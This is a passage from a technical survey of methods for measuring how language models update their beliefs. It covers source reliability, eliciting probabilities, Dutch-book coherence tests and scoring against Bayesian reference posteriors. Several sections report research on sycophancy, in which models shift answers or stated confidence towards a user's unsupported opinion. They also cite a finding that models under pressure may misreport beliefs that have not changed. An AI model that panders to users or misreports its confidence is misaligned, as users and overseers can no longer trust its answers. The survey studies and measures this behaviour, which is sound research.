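Yang and Yeung describe $p$ as the model's own prior strength, but they calculate it from the cues and never ask the model. This matters when models misread the cues. In the July experiments, the confidence stated by Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, differed from the calculated posterior by 0.11 on average. That is more than the 0.1 spacing between the bands of prior strength in the threshold benchmark.

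Suppose the cues justify a probability of 0.8 for an answer but the model gives it 0.7, and a source with a reliability of 0.75 disagrees. The model changes its answer, which is correct given its own estimate, but the benchmark marks the change as an error. The model's mistake was in reading the cues, and the score doesn't separate this from gullibility towards the source. For the same reason, a model that is overconfident in its reading of the cues can look stubborn.

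The test could instead use the model's stated confidence as $p$, but then a model that had badly misread the cues would pass as long as it updated consistently from its wrong starting point. This would measure coherence rather than the posterior fidelity that the calculated $p$ tests. Scoring each answer both ways would show whether the model went wrong in reading the cues or in updating, and the July benchmark already collects the initial confidence this requires.

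### What the rule takes for granted

*The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* traces the practice of summing up a witness in one number to a formula for the strength of testimony proposed by Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. The formula leaves out many relevant details of the situation in which a witness speaks. Partly for this reason, many thinkers of the late nineteenth century, such as John Venn, gave up analysing testimony with probabilities. Yang and Yeung's benchmarks can use a single number because their rule assumes two possible answers, equal error rates in both directions, a source that is independent of the cues, and a known reliability.

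With more than two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no longer uninformative. Suppose there are four answers and the source's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones. It names each wrong answer one time in six, so its endorsement triples the odds of an answer against each alternative. With ten answers, the odds rise by a factor of nine. Shapira and colleagues told models what percentage of previous questions a source had answered correctly, then had the source endorse a wrong option on a multiple-choice question. In experiments like these, even a source with a modest percentage can deserve considerable weight.

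The rule that $r$ must exceed $p$ still holds after this change if the model's remaining belief is also spread evenly over the other answers, because the extra factor cancels. Suppose the favoured answer has a probability of 0.7 and each of three others has 0.1. A source that is right half the time names one of the three. The favoured answer should fall to 0.58 and the named one should rise to 0.25, so the model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. If there were only two possible answers, the same source should not change the model's confidence.

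Unequal error rates cause a different problem. A user might say "B" nine times in ten when B is correct, but also six times in ten when A is correct. On evenly balanced questions he is right 65 percent of the time. His "B" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as that of a symmetrical source with $r$ = 0.6, while his "A" has a ratio of 4, which corresponds to $r$ = 0.8. A prompt that gave his accuracy as 65 percent would therefore overstate the strength of his "B" and understate that of his "A". In the extreme case, a user objects to every answer the model gives. His objection is equally probable whether the model is right or wrong, so it carries no information, however often he turns out to be correct.

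The threshold benchmark stipulates that the source reports independently, which excludes both this habitual objector and a source who has seen only the cues the model has already counted, and so adds nothing new. Real disagreements often involve the second kind of source, since a user who disputes a model's reading of a contract has usually read the same contract.

The benchmarks also assume that the source reports the answer itself, but many witnesses report an observation and leave others to draw the conclusion. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, models such a witness with two kinds of box. One kind holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black. Seeing a white ball drawn favours the all-white box by 13 to 1. If we don't see the ball, but a witness who misreports colours one time in ten says it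 was white, the ratio falls to about 5.6 to 1, because the mixed box usually yields a black ball, which the witness might call white. A witness who was 90 percent accurate about the box itself would provide a ratio of 9 to 1. A stated percentage therefore determines the weight of testimony only if the prompt also makes clear what the source is right about.

### When the reliability is unknown

People rarely know exactly how reliable a speaker is, and what the speaker says is itself a clue. Take again a source that is equally likely to be always right or always guessing at random between "true" and "false". It asserts a claim that has a prior of 0.1. Before it spoke, the probabilities that it would make this assertion in each of the four possible situations were:

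| | Source always right | Source guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Claim false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 |

These add up to 0.3. The cases where the claim is true have a total probability of 0.075, so the claim's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.075/0.3 = 0.25. The cases where the source is perfect have a total probability of 0.05, so the probability that it is perfect falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.167. The listener should therefore become more confident in the claim while trusting the speaker less. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* makes the same point about miracles, that the prior improbability of a report reasonably affects our running estimate of the witness's reliability.

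Uncertainty about the source's reliability doesn't change the first update. The source is right 75 percent of the time on average, and a source with a known reliability of 0.75 would also have raised the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.25. As long as errors are symmetrical, only the average reliability matters for a single assertion. The source in the threshold benchmark makes only one assertion, so assuming that its reliability is known is less of a problem than it first appears.

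The difference appears at the next assertion. If the uncertain source follows its improbable claim with an unrelated one whose prior is one half, the probability of the second claim should rise only to 0.58, rather than the 0.75 it would have reached without the first. A test with one assertion per problem can't show whether a model learns to distrust a speaker in this way. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) includes a test in which a source states a rate and the model then sees actual outcomes. The reference calculation discounts a less reliable source from the start and drops that source's rate once the outcomes contradict it.

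Experiments suggest that people judge speakers by what they say. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 people rated the reliability of various sources from 0 to 10, then rated them again after reading what each had claimed. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. Unexpected claims also have the larger effect in the calculation for the perfect-or-guessing source, where a claim with a prior of 0.9 raises the chance that the source is perfect by 0.14, while one with a prior of 0.1 lowers it by 0.33.

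A companion experiment measured 99 people's belief in claims such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. The speaker was a clinical nurse specialist for some participants and a drug addict for others. Across six topics, reliable speakers raised a claim's rating by about 1.8 points, and unreliable ones lowered it by about 0.7. An unreliable speaker who was merely guessing should have had no effect, so Collins and colleagues take the fall as support for a model in which a source can be "anti-reliable". Such a source is wrong more often than right, which makes its assertions evidence for the opposite. The valium example is a poor test of this, since an addict has an obvious motive for recommending the drug. Participants also rated how convincing each claim was, which is not quite the same as its probability.

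Yang and Yeung's grid includes no reliability below 0.5, so it leaves out anti-reliable sources, which are wrong more often than right. The formula also covers these sources. If one with $r$ = 0.2 contradicts an answer whose prior strength is 0.7, the probability of that answer should rise to 0.90. A model that had learned to ignore unreliable speakers would stay at 0.7. Adding such sources would take little work and would distinguish a model that uses the stated number from one that sorts speakers into those to follow and those to ignore.

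The stated reliability may itself be false. In the threshold benchmark, the source reports its own reliability, so a claim to be right 95 percent of the time may be exaggerated. Yang and Yeung examine this in a separate test, in which an independent audit gives the source's accuracy and the source claims a conflicting figure. The correct response is to go by the audit. They vary the order of the two statements so that a preference for the later figure isn't mistaken for a preference for the audit. The July benchmark has a comparable check, in which a source is labeled "reliable" or "unreliable" but its record of past answers contradicts the label, and the correct response is to go by the record.

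### What a bare opinion is worth

Most users state an opinion, such as "I think it's B", without giving a figure for their reliability. Yang and Yeung give such a statement no weight, because testimony in their world enters the calculation only through a stated reliability. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) hold that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. Shapira and colleagues take an intermediate view, that it is usually weak evidence.

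How much these views differ in practice depends on how confident the model was in its answer. Suppose a reasonable reader thinks that people who object without giving reasons are right 55 percent of the time. An objection should then lower the probability of an answer from 0.8 to 0.77, and changing the answer would be justified only if such people were right more than 80 percent of the time. Anyone who thinks an opinion without reasons is weak evidence must therefore agree with Yang and Yeung that changing this answer is a mistake. But if the answer's probability was 0.6, an objector who is right 65 percent of the time would justify changing it, and many users are that well informed about their own work or health. A small drop in confidence is an error only if the opinion has no weight as evidence.

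Atwell and colleagues compare speakers so that they don't have to choose a weight for the opinion. They present the same opinion once as the user's and once as an unspecified third party's, and attribute the extra shift towards the user to sycophancy. The comparison is fair if the user knows no more than the third party. A user describing his own symptoms probably knows more, while one who has just asked what a word means probably knows less, in which case the comparison would understate the sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues also expect the third party's opinion to cause some sycophancy, because quoting only one side may suggest that the user agrees with it. If so, the comparison subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure.

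Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, justify giving a user's stance close to zero weight by restricting the questions. They agree that a patient who changes his mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis isn't being sycophantic. So they choose factual claims on which a user is very unlikely to have evidence the model lacks, write prompts that offer no new evidence, and discard a prompt if either of two judging models finds any. They count any remaining tendency of the model's expressed support to follow the user's stance as pandering. The restriction is sensible. One of their claims, for example, concerns the average effect of daily social media use on teenage anxiety and depression, and a model trained on the research has little to learn from one more person's hunch about it.

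A user's opinion can still carry information after the arguments are removed from a prompt. A Pander Score of 20 means that the model moves, on the log-odds scale, a fifth as far as the user's stance. At that score, a user who sounds 90 percent sure shifts the model, relative to a neutral user, as much as a source with a reliability of about 0.61 should. That shift seems too large for a hunch about social media research and too small for a nurse's statement about her own ward. Botas and colleagues concede that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test. Such a model would do badly on Yang and Yeung's benchmarks, which also include sources that it should follow.

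Shapira and colleagues decline to say how much weight a user's opinion should get. They call the user's influence excessive in clear cases, such as when the claim is plainly false, and argue that for intermediate signals the right weight depends on the role we want the system to play and on the stakes. I am not convinced that it depends on the stakes. Stakes affect what a model should do with a doubtful belief, such as whether to urge the user to see a doctor, but they don't make the user any more likely to be right. The weight of a bare opinion is largely a factual matter. It depends on how often users who object without reasons are right, for a given kind of question and level of confidence in the model's answer.

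Tests that don't state a speaker's reliability can't settle this, but they can show whether a model distinguishes between kinds of speaker. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models the same sentence either as something they had learned or after the words "Someone said that". The reported version moved the models' probabilities less in 13 of 15 configurations. The dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the belief, so Jhang makes no claim about how much. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze et al., 2026) attributes claims to named sources. One version of its prompt tells the model to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones, which ranks the sources but doesn't specify the size of each update.

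A user whose opinion carries no information is a null source, and using one avoids the dispute over how much weight to give an opinion of unknown reliability. If a prompt says that the user is right half the time on a two-answer question, all sides agree that his opinion should not change the model's belief. A model that changes its belief anyway is either giving the user too much weight or disbelieving the stated figure.

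## Reading a belief out of a language model

To show that a null source has changed a model's belief, a tester needs to measure that belief as a number before and after the source's message. Elicitation, the procedure that produces these numbers, can change the result. Edwards's students looked much more cautious when they reported their beliefs by spreading washers over two pegs than when they set a pointer on a scale of odds. With a language model, the tester can ask for a probability, read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or count its answers over many runs. These three methods can give different results.

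### A probability stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability, which is the same quantity that the reference posterior supplies. For their questions about future events, Filbry and colleagues tell the model to reply with one decimal number between 0 and 1. This method works even with closed models and with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

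The method assumes that a model can accurately quantify its own uncertainty, but the figures tend to be coarse. Of the 32 example answers that Filbry and colleagues print, 30 are multiples of five percent. A model that rounds like this can't show a correct update from 0.60 to 0.61. Near certainty, rounding also hides a lot of evidence, since rounding 0.97 to 0.95 cuts the odds from about 32:1 to 19:1.

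Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that smaller open models tended not to state their confidence in the form the prompt required, so they ran their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

### The probability of an answer token

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Samanta and colleagues label the possible outcomes with letters, ask the model for a letter, and read the probabilities at the point where the answer should come. For outcome A, they add the probabilities of "A" and "a", with or without a leading space, and divide by the total for all the permitted letters. If the A tokens have a total probability of 0.45, the B tokens 0.30 and all other tokens 0.25, the model's belief in outcome A is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

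When the letters have a total probability below 0.01, the program records an even split and flags the result. Anyone who ignores the flag will mistake an unreadable answer for a belief that the options are equally likely, which is the correct belief in some tasks.

The probability that a model writes a letter need not equal the probability of the outcome. The coin prompt reads "Predict the next flip" and allows only A or B. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time should always answer "heads", which is right on 75 percent of flips. Answering "heads" on only three flips in four would be right on 62.5 percent. A model that made the best prediction would therefore put nearly all its token probability on heads, and the test would score it as highly overconfident. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities often move towards 0 or 1, which they interpret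 as over-updating, but models that choose the likelier answer would produce the same pattern. Asking the same models to state the probability of heads would help to separate the two explanations.

Token probabilities also stop measuring a model's confidence once it has reasoned in writing. If its reasoning ends with "so the answer is A", the probability of A as the next answer token will be close to 1, however doubtful the argument was. In a study using the game Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues measured beliefs with token probabilities for non-reasoning models and stated probabilities for reasoning models. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the different methods of measurement.

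### Rotating the options

Models can favour an answer letter regardless of what it stands for. Swapping the labels and averaging the two readings can cancel this bias. Suppose a model's belief in heads is 0.6, but it adds 0.1 to whichever option is labelled A and subtracts 0.1 from the one labelled B. The reading for heads is 0.7 when heads is A and 0.5 when heads is B, which averages to the model's belief of 0.6. The same readings can be used to measure the bias. Option A gets 0.7 in one version and 0.5 in the other, an average of 0.6, whereas an unbiased model would give it an average of 0.5.

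With more than two options, Samanta and colleagues shift every option along by one letter in each new query. For the four viewer types in the film task, the labels are:

| Query | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
| 2 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 1 |
| 3 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| 4 | Type 4 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |

Each type appears once in every row and once in every column, an arrangement that mathematicians call a Latin square. Let $p$ be the unbiased probability of one option and $\delta_\ell$ the amount that letter $\ell$ adds. The probabilities in any one query sum to one with or without the bias, so the $\delta_\ell$ must sum to zero. Over $K$ queries the option meets each letter once, and its average reading is

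$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}(p+\delta_\ell)=p+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\delta_\ell=p$$

Five options need only five queries this way, whereas trying every possible order would take 120.

The proof assumes that a letter adds the same amount whatever the belief. That can't hold near certainty, since adding 0.1 to 0.95 would give a probability above one. Suppose instead that the letter A triples the odds of its option relative to B. A model with a belief of 0.9, or odds of 9, would then give odds of 27 (a probability of 0.964) in one version and 3 (0.75) in the other. The two probabilities average 0.857, so the rotation leaves an error that pulls the reading towards 0.5, which looks like under-updating. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.9 exactly in this case. A model that always answers A gets a reading of 0.5, and only the measured letter bias shows that this reading is worthless.

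### The frequency of repeated answers

A tester can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. This requires no access to token probabilities, and the model can reason afresh on each run, so the counts reflect how often its reasoning leads to each answer. If the model answers immediately with a single letter, the counts only estimate the token probabilities, less precisely than reading them directly. For example, if a model answers A 75% of the time, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.1.

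The count depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. With two possible answers, sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$. A model with a token probability of 0.75 for A would answer A 83 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.7, and every time at zero. The count also has the same problem as "Predict the next flip", because it too records choices between answers.

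Kim and colleagues compared all three methods on the same evidence. In one experiment, they gave models passages that supported the correct answer to a science question but differed in reliability, for example by citing a reputable authority or an anonymous post. Stated confidence and sampled confidence were higher with the more reliable passages, but token probability was not. In another experiment, they supplied passages from a different question, which should not have affected confidence. Stated confidence and token probability fell, but sampled confidence didn't. On the science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.71.

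These experiments have no reference posterior, so they can't show which method was most accurate. They also measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the irrelevant passages changed some of the answers, so a drop in average confidence is not the same as a drop in belief in one fixed hypothesis. But a researcher using only one of the methods would have reached a conclusion about whether these models respond to reliability that depended on which method they chose.

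### What a prediction hides

Even a perfect reading of the next-flip probability gives only part of a belief about a coin. It equals the mean of the model's distribution over the bias $\theta$, and very different distributions have the same mean. These five beliefs all put the next flip at 0.5:

| Belief about the coin | Next flip is heads | Next two are both heads | Next flip is heads, after seeing one more head |
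|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Flat prior, then 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.5 | 0.252 | 0.505 |
| Flat prior, then 1 head and 1 tail | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Flat prior, no flips yet | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The beliefs differ in their spread, which determines how far the next flip should move them. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their question can't recover the spread, and they compare only the means. One more question would reveal it. The probability that the next two flips both land heads is the average of $\theta^2$, which is the square of the mean plus the variance:

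$$P(\text{two heads})=E[\theta^2]=E[\theta]^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

Tracking the next-flip probability as flips arrive gives indirect evidence of how spread out the model's belief is. A large change after one more head suggests that the belief was broad, but it could also come from a bad update of a narrow belief. The question about viewer types measures the spread directly, because its four probabilities are the whole distribution.

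### A structured report in two passes

In the Bayesian-witness benchmark of *Resist and Update*, a program extracts the answer, confidence and caveat from the text the model writes. On a two-answer question, the answer and confidence together give a probability, so "B, 60 percent" means a probability of 0.4 for A. The format keeps the answer, confidence and caveat separate, so it can show when a model keeps its answer under pressure but becomes less confident.

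The answer, confidence and caveat in a model's report are not equally trustworthy. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 98 percent of the time before any pressure, but its stated confidence was off by 0.11 on average. The 3-billion-parameter version was right 92 percent of the time, with an average confidence error of 0.13. Yang and Yeung also found that the models add caveats too readily, and that the program had more trouble extracting reports from Llama-3.1-8B. The reference posterior doesn't directly show when a caveat is warranted, because Bayes' rule gives a probability but not the level of doubt that deserves a warning.

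Yang and Yeung call their two-pass procedure belief escrow, because the model commits to a report before it sees the pressure or the new source. They compare the second report with the first so that a model's initial misreading of the cues doesn't count as a response to the user. Because two reports can differ by chance, they also run a control in which the second pass changes only the writing style or the source's prestige. Neither change altered any answer from the two Qwen models, and the larger model's confidence shifted by only 0.02 to 0.03, so shifts under pressure that are much larger than this are not noise.

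Subtracting the first report from the second removes a constant error but not one that grows with confidence. Suppose a model always reports a figure halfway between its belief and 0.5. A source with a reliability of 0.75 contradicts its belief, which correctly falls from 0.8 to 0.571. Its reports fall from 0.65 to 0.536, half the correct amount, so the model appears to under-update. If the first report stays in the conversation, a model may also repeat it to be consistent, which would look like resistance to the source.

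### One message or many

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on both versions of the coin task, one with a single flip per message and the other with all the flips in one prompt. The smaller models' beliefs differed visibly between the two versions, and the gap shrank as the models got larger.

Qwen2.5-3B had the largest gap, so the researchers varied how many flips each message contained. The average distance from the reference, in percentage points, was:

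| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that spreading very short items over many messages causes the trouble, because a conversation with ten flips per message gave better results than a single message with all hundred. This conclusion fits the figures, but the rise at 50 is unexplained and the comparison covers only one small model.

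None of these results is good. Always answering 0.5 would give an average error of about 17 points, so with one flip per message Qwen2.5-3B did worse than if it had ignored the coin. Unreadable answers can't explain this, because the program records them as 0.5. Miscounting can't explain it either, because the final message gives the totals. Someone who tested only the one-flip format could easily mistake this for a failure to weigh evidence.

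In the film task, the assistant's turns between ratings contain the model's latest guess at the viewer's type, whereas in the coin task they contain only "Noted." This makes the film task closer to a real conversation, but an early wrong guess stays in the context and may affect later ones.

### Dutch books

Researchers can also check a model's probabilities against one another. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to an event happening and 0.5 to it not happening. He should then accept 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell him both tickets for 1.10, and exactly one of them will pay 1, so he loses 0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. One exists whenever a person's probabilities break the rules of probability, so searching for Dutch books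 tests whether the probabilities are coherent.

Filbry and colleagues ran this test with questions about politics, markets and technology. They took the basic event in each scenario from a public forecasting benchmark, and wrote the negations, extra thresholds and alternative wordings themselves. There were ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- An event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to one.
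- A harder threshold can't be more probable than an easier one. Each scenario has six thresholds, such as the share of the Donbass that Russia will control.
- Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B (an open Google model) and Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50 percent for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88 percent chance that it wouldn't. It also gave Russia a higher chance of holding at least 75 percent of the Donbass than of holding at least 70 percent.

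All three models broke the rules of probability much less often when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the same conversation. Gemini broke them in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules, but nothing keeps their judgments consistent across separate conversations.

The high violation rates across conversations probably overstate the incoherence. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any discrepancy as a violation, because a bookmaker can turn a small one into a large loss by raising the stakes. Suppose a model answers a question with 30, 35 or 40 percent, each equally likely. Two conversations would then disagree two times in three even if the wording were identical. Asking each question twice in the same words would show how many violations come from random variation.

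In a few of the pairs, the two questions also lack the exact logical relation that the pair assumes. One pair treats Elon Musk being removed as head of Tesla and still holding the post at the end of the year as the only possible outcomes. He could also resign, so the two probabilities may properly add up to less than one. Another pair treats a court "blocking" postal restrictions on mail-in ballots as the same event as "striking down" the restrictions, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen gave these probabilities of 70 and 60 percent respectively, and a careful lawyer might also rate blocking as more likely.

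The low rates within one conversation are reassuring for tests like ProteinWorld, where the model receives all the evidence and returns a whole distribution in one place, but they don't show that the model's probabilities are well founded. A model that sees its earlier answer of 35 percent can subtract it from 100 to get the probability of the opposite outcome, and the two answers will be coherent even if the first was arbitrary.

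### Whether there is a belief to read

If the reading changes with the method, the wording and the conversation, the model may have no stable belief, and asking the question may produce the number it was supposed to measure. Researchers leave this possibility open. Samanta and colleagues say their probes yield an elicited distribution, not a direct readout of an internal belief. Kim and colleagues decline to conclude from their results whether language models have beliefs.

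The objection is stronger for a question about the 2028 presidential election than for one about an urn. To answer the election question, the model has to assemble a judgment from what it learned in training, and it may do so differently each time. In a constructed task like the urn problem, the prompt supplies the evidence, and a correct calculation gives the same answer in every conversation. If the model's answers vary, some of them are wrong, and the benchmark can measure that error whether or not we think the model has beliefs.

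A score against the reference posterior can therefore describe a model together with an elicitation procedure, without assuming that the model has a belief apart from its answers. Yang and Yeung make the stronger claim that models under pressure misreport beliefs that have not changed, which can be true only if a model has a belief distinct from its report. Comparing reports cannot establish this by itself, so they also examine and alter the model's internal activity.

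## Scoring a belief against the reference posterior

Suppose the rules of a task give answer A a probability of 0.8. One model reports 0.95 and another reports 0.65, both off by 0.15. Some scoring rules penalize both errors equally, while others penalize the first far more. When the task includes a source who disagrees, testers often score only whether the model changed its answer, so the result depends heavily on which changes they count.

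### Distances between two beliefs

Let $b(h)$ be the probability that the reference posterior gives to hypothesis $h$, and $q(h)$ the probability that the model gives it. The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_h|q(h)-b(h)|$$

With two possible answers, total variation distance is the gap between the model's probability and the reference probability for either answer, so both models score 0.15. With more answers, it is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other answers to match the reference. Equal gaps count equally, so reporting 0.51 instead of 0.50 adds as much to the score as reporting 0.99 instead of 0.98, although the second error roughly doubles the odds.

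Samanta and colleagues use total variation distance for viewer types and film ratings. Their coin question yields only the probability of heads, so they score it by the absolute error of the mean, which is the gap between the model's mean and the reference's. This measure captures errors in the mean but not in the shape of the belief. Suppose the reference posterior gives a film an equal chance of getting one star or five, and a model puts all its probability on three. The error of the mean is zero, but the total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

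For tasks whose posterior cannot be calculated, Samanta and colleagues measure error against the true answer instead. Even a perfect reasoner would have some error by this measure until the evidence settles the question, so the lowest possible error is above zero and unknown.

Filbry and colleagues use the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)=\sum_h b(h)\ln\frac{b(h)}{q(h)}$$

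For each hypothesis, the logarithm compares the probability it deserves with the probability the model gave it, and the reference posterior supplies the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the reports of 0.95 and 0.65, the divergences are

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.95}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}\approx0.140,\qquad 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.65}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.35}\approx0.054$$

The overconfident report costs more than twice as much, because it gives answer B only a quarter of the probability that B deserves.

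Swapping $b$ and $q$ gives the reverse divergence, which penalizes a model for leaving probability on a hypothesis that the reference has ruled out. Filbry and colleagues chose the forward direction because they consider it worse for a scientist to discard a valid hypothesis early than to discard an invalid one late. In their protein example, the reference gives Xylocorein 0.967, Nebulase 0.033 and the other two classes almost nothing. A cautious model that moved 0.01 from Xylocorein to each of those two classes would have a forward divergence of 0.02 nats, but its reverse divergence would be very large.

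A model that gave Xylocorein a probability of 1 would be only 0.033 from the reference posterior in total variation, but its forward divergence would be infinite because the formula divides by the model's probability for Nebulase, which is zero. Filbry and colleagues therefore raise every probability below $10^{-6}$ to that floor and rescale the total to one. The model then scores 0.311 nats. A model that gave Xylocorein 0.65 and Nebulase 0.35 would score about the same (0.306 nats), even though it is nearly ten times as far from the reference in total variation.

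The floor is a convention, but its value affects the score. With a floor of $10^{-4}$, the certain model would score only 0.16. An average over 40 runs can therefore depend heavily on a few reports of exactly zero, which a model that rounds its probabilities will easily produce.

### Telling over-updating from under-updating

None of these distances shows whether a model moved too far or not far enough. The ratio of its log-odds to the reference log-odds does, provided the task starts from even odds:

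$$\frac{\operatorname{logit}(0.95)}{\operatorname{logit}(0.8)}=\frac{2.94}{1.39}\approx2.12,\qquad\frac{\operatorname{logit}(0.65)}{\operatorname{logit}(0.8)}=\frac{0.62}{1.39}\approx0.45$$

A ratio above one means over-updating, and one between zero and one means under-updating. Suppose the correct 0.8 came from two cues that are each right two times in three. The model that reports 0.95 would need a little over four such cues to justify its answer, and the model that reports 0.65 would need less than one. The constants that Edwards fitted to his cautious students express the same idea.

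The simple ratio is misleading when the prior is uneven. If the cues have already brought the probability of A to 0.8 and a source with a reliability of 0.75 then contradicts A, the correct probability falls to 0.571. A model that ignores the source stays at 0.8, so its log-odds are 4.8 times the reference log-odds. That ratio suggests the model has greatly over-updated, when it hasn't updated at all. Dividing the model's change in log-odds by the correct change gives zero, as it should. But this second ratio is undefined for a null source, where the correct change is zero, and both ratios fail if the model reports 0 or 1, because the log-odds are then infinite.

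Fitting a line to many cases avoids dividing by a single small change. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, do this for people and for several versions of ChatGPT, using bingo cages in place of urns. They give the prior and the evidence separate weights:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{report})=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})+\beta_2\operatorname{logit}(\text{prior})+\text{noise}$$

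A perfect reasoner has $\beta_0=0$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$. In one of the reanalyzed experiments, two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are marked, and the participant sees six draws. If cage A has a prior probability of one third and four of the six balls drawn are marked, its posterior probability is 0.41. Someone who ignores the prior ($\beta_2=0$) gets 0.58 and picks cage A, even though cage B is more probable. A test that always starts from even odds would not reveal this error, because the logit of the prior would always be zero.

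An average weight can also hide differences between kinds of evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares a language model's changes in confidence with an ideal observer's. The model's changes were 2.58 times the ideal size after opposing advice but 1.095 times after supporting advice.

Some researchers instead summarize updating by how far a model's beliefs move from their starting point. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) argues that the resulting slope can't measure updating skill on its own because it depends on the starting belief. A model that already assigns the truth a probability of 0.9 can raise it by at most 0.1. Dividing each change by the largest possible increase, as education researchers do with test scores, doesn't remove this dependence for Bayesian updates. Evidence with a likelihood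 ratio of three should raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.75, half of the possible increase, but from 0.9 to 0.964, nearly two thirds of it.

Random error in a model's first report can also look like a change in belief. If the model's belief is steady at 0.6 but its first report happens to be 0.7, the next report will probably be lower even though the belief hasn't changed. Known-posterior tasks can avoid this problem because the tester can compare the model's answer with the stated prior and the calculated evidence instead of with its noisy first report.

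Even a perfect match at one moment doesn't guarantee that the next update will be right, because beliefs with the same mean can rest on different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* measures that amount by asking how many new coin flips a model's existing belief is worth. The test varies the share of heads in the old evidence and in $m$ new flips, then estimates how strongly the final prediction follows each. If the slope for the old share is $a$ and the slope for the new share is $S$, the belief's weight is

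$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For a perfect reasoner who starts from a flat prior and has seen 64 flips followed by 16 new ones, the slopes are 64/82 and 16/82. Their ratio is 4, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64, which matches the number of earlier flips. A model that always reports a figure halfway between its belief and 0.5 halves both slopes and gets the same weight, so this distortion doesn't affect the measure.

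### Why calibration is not enough

The urn player who always says "one half" is calibrated but ignores all the evidence. A model can also be calibrated and respond to evidence but still update badly, which may be harder for a tester to notice.

In the urn game with even odds and two draws, one player uses both balls, one uses only the first, and one always says "one half". The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability of urn A and the outcome, which is 1 if the urn is A and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better.

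| Player | Calibrated | Brier score | Average forward KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both balls | Yes | 0.150 | 0 |
| Counts only the first ball | Yes | 0.188 | 0.099 |
| Always says one half | Yes | 0.250 | 0.230 |

Someone who updates correctly on only part of the evidence is still calibrated. The player who counts only the first ball assigns urn A a 75 percent probability whenever that ball is red, and the urn is A in 75 percent of those games. A model that used only the first message of a long conversation could therefore pass a calibration test.

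The Brier score ranks the three players correctly, but a tester needs a reference posterior to judge whether 0.188 is a good score, because the best possible score depends on how informative the evidence is. The reference shows that the best expected score in this game is 0.150. The player's excess of about 0.038 equals its average squared distance from the reference.

A model can also have a good Brier score and still update by the wrong amount. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis, one at a time. On a measure of update size, the model with the best Brier score had a slope of 0.41 and scored worse than two related models that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning.

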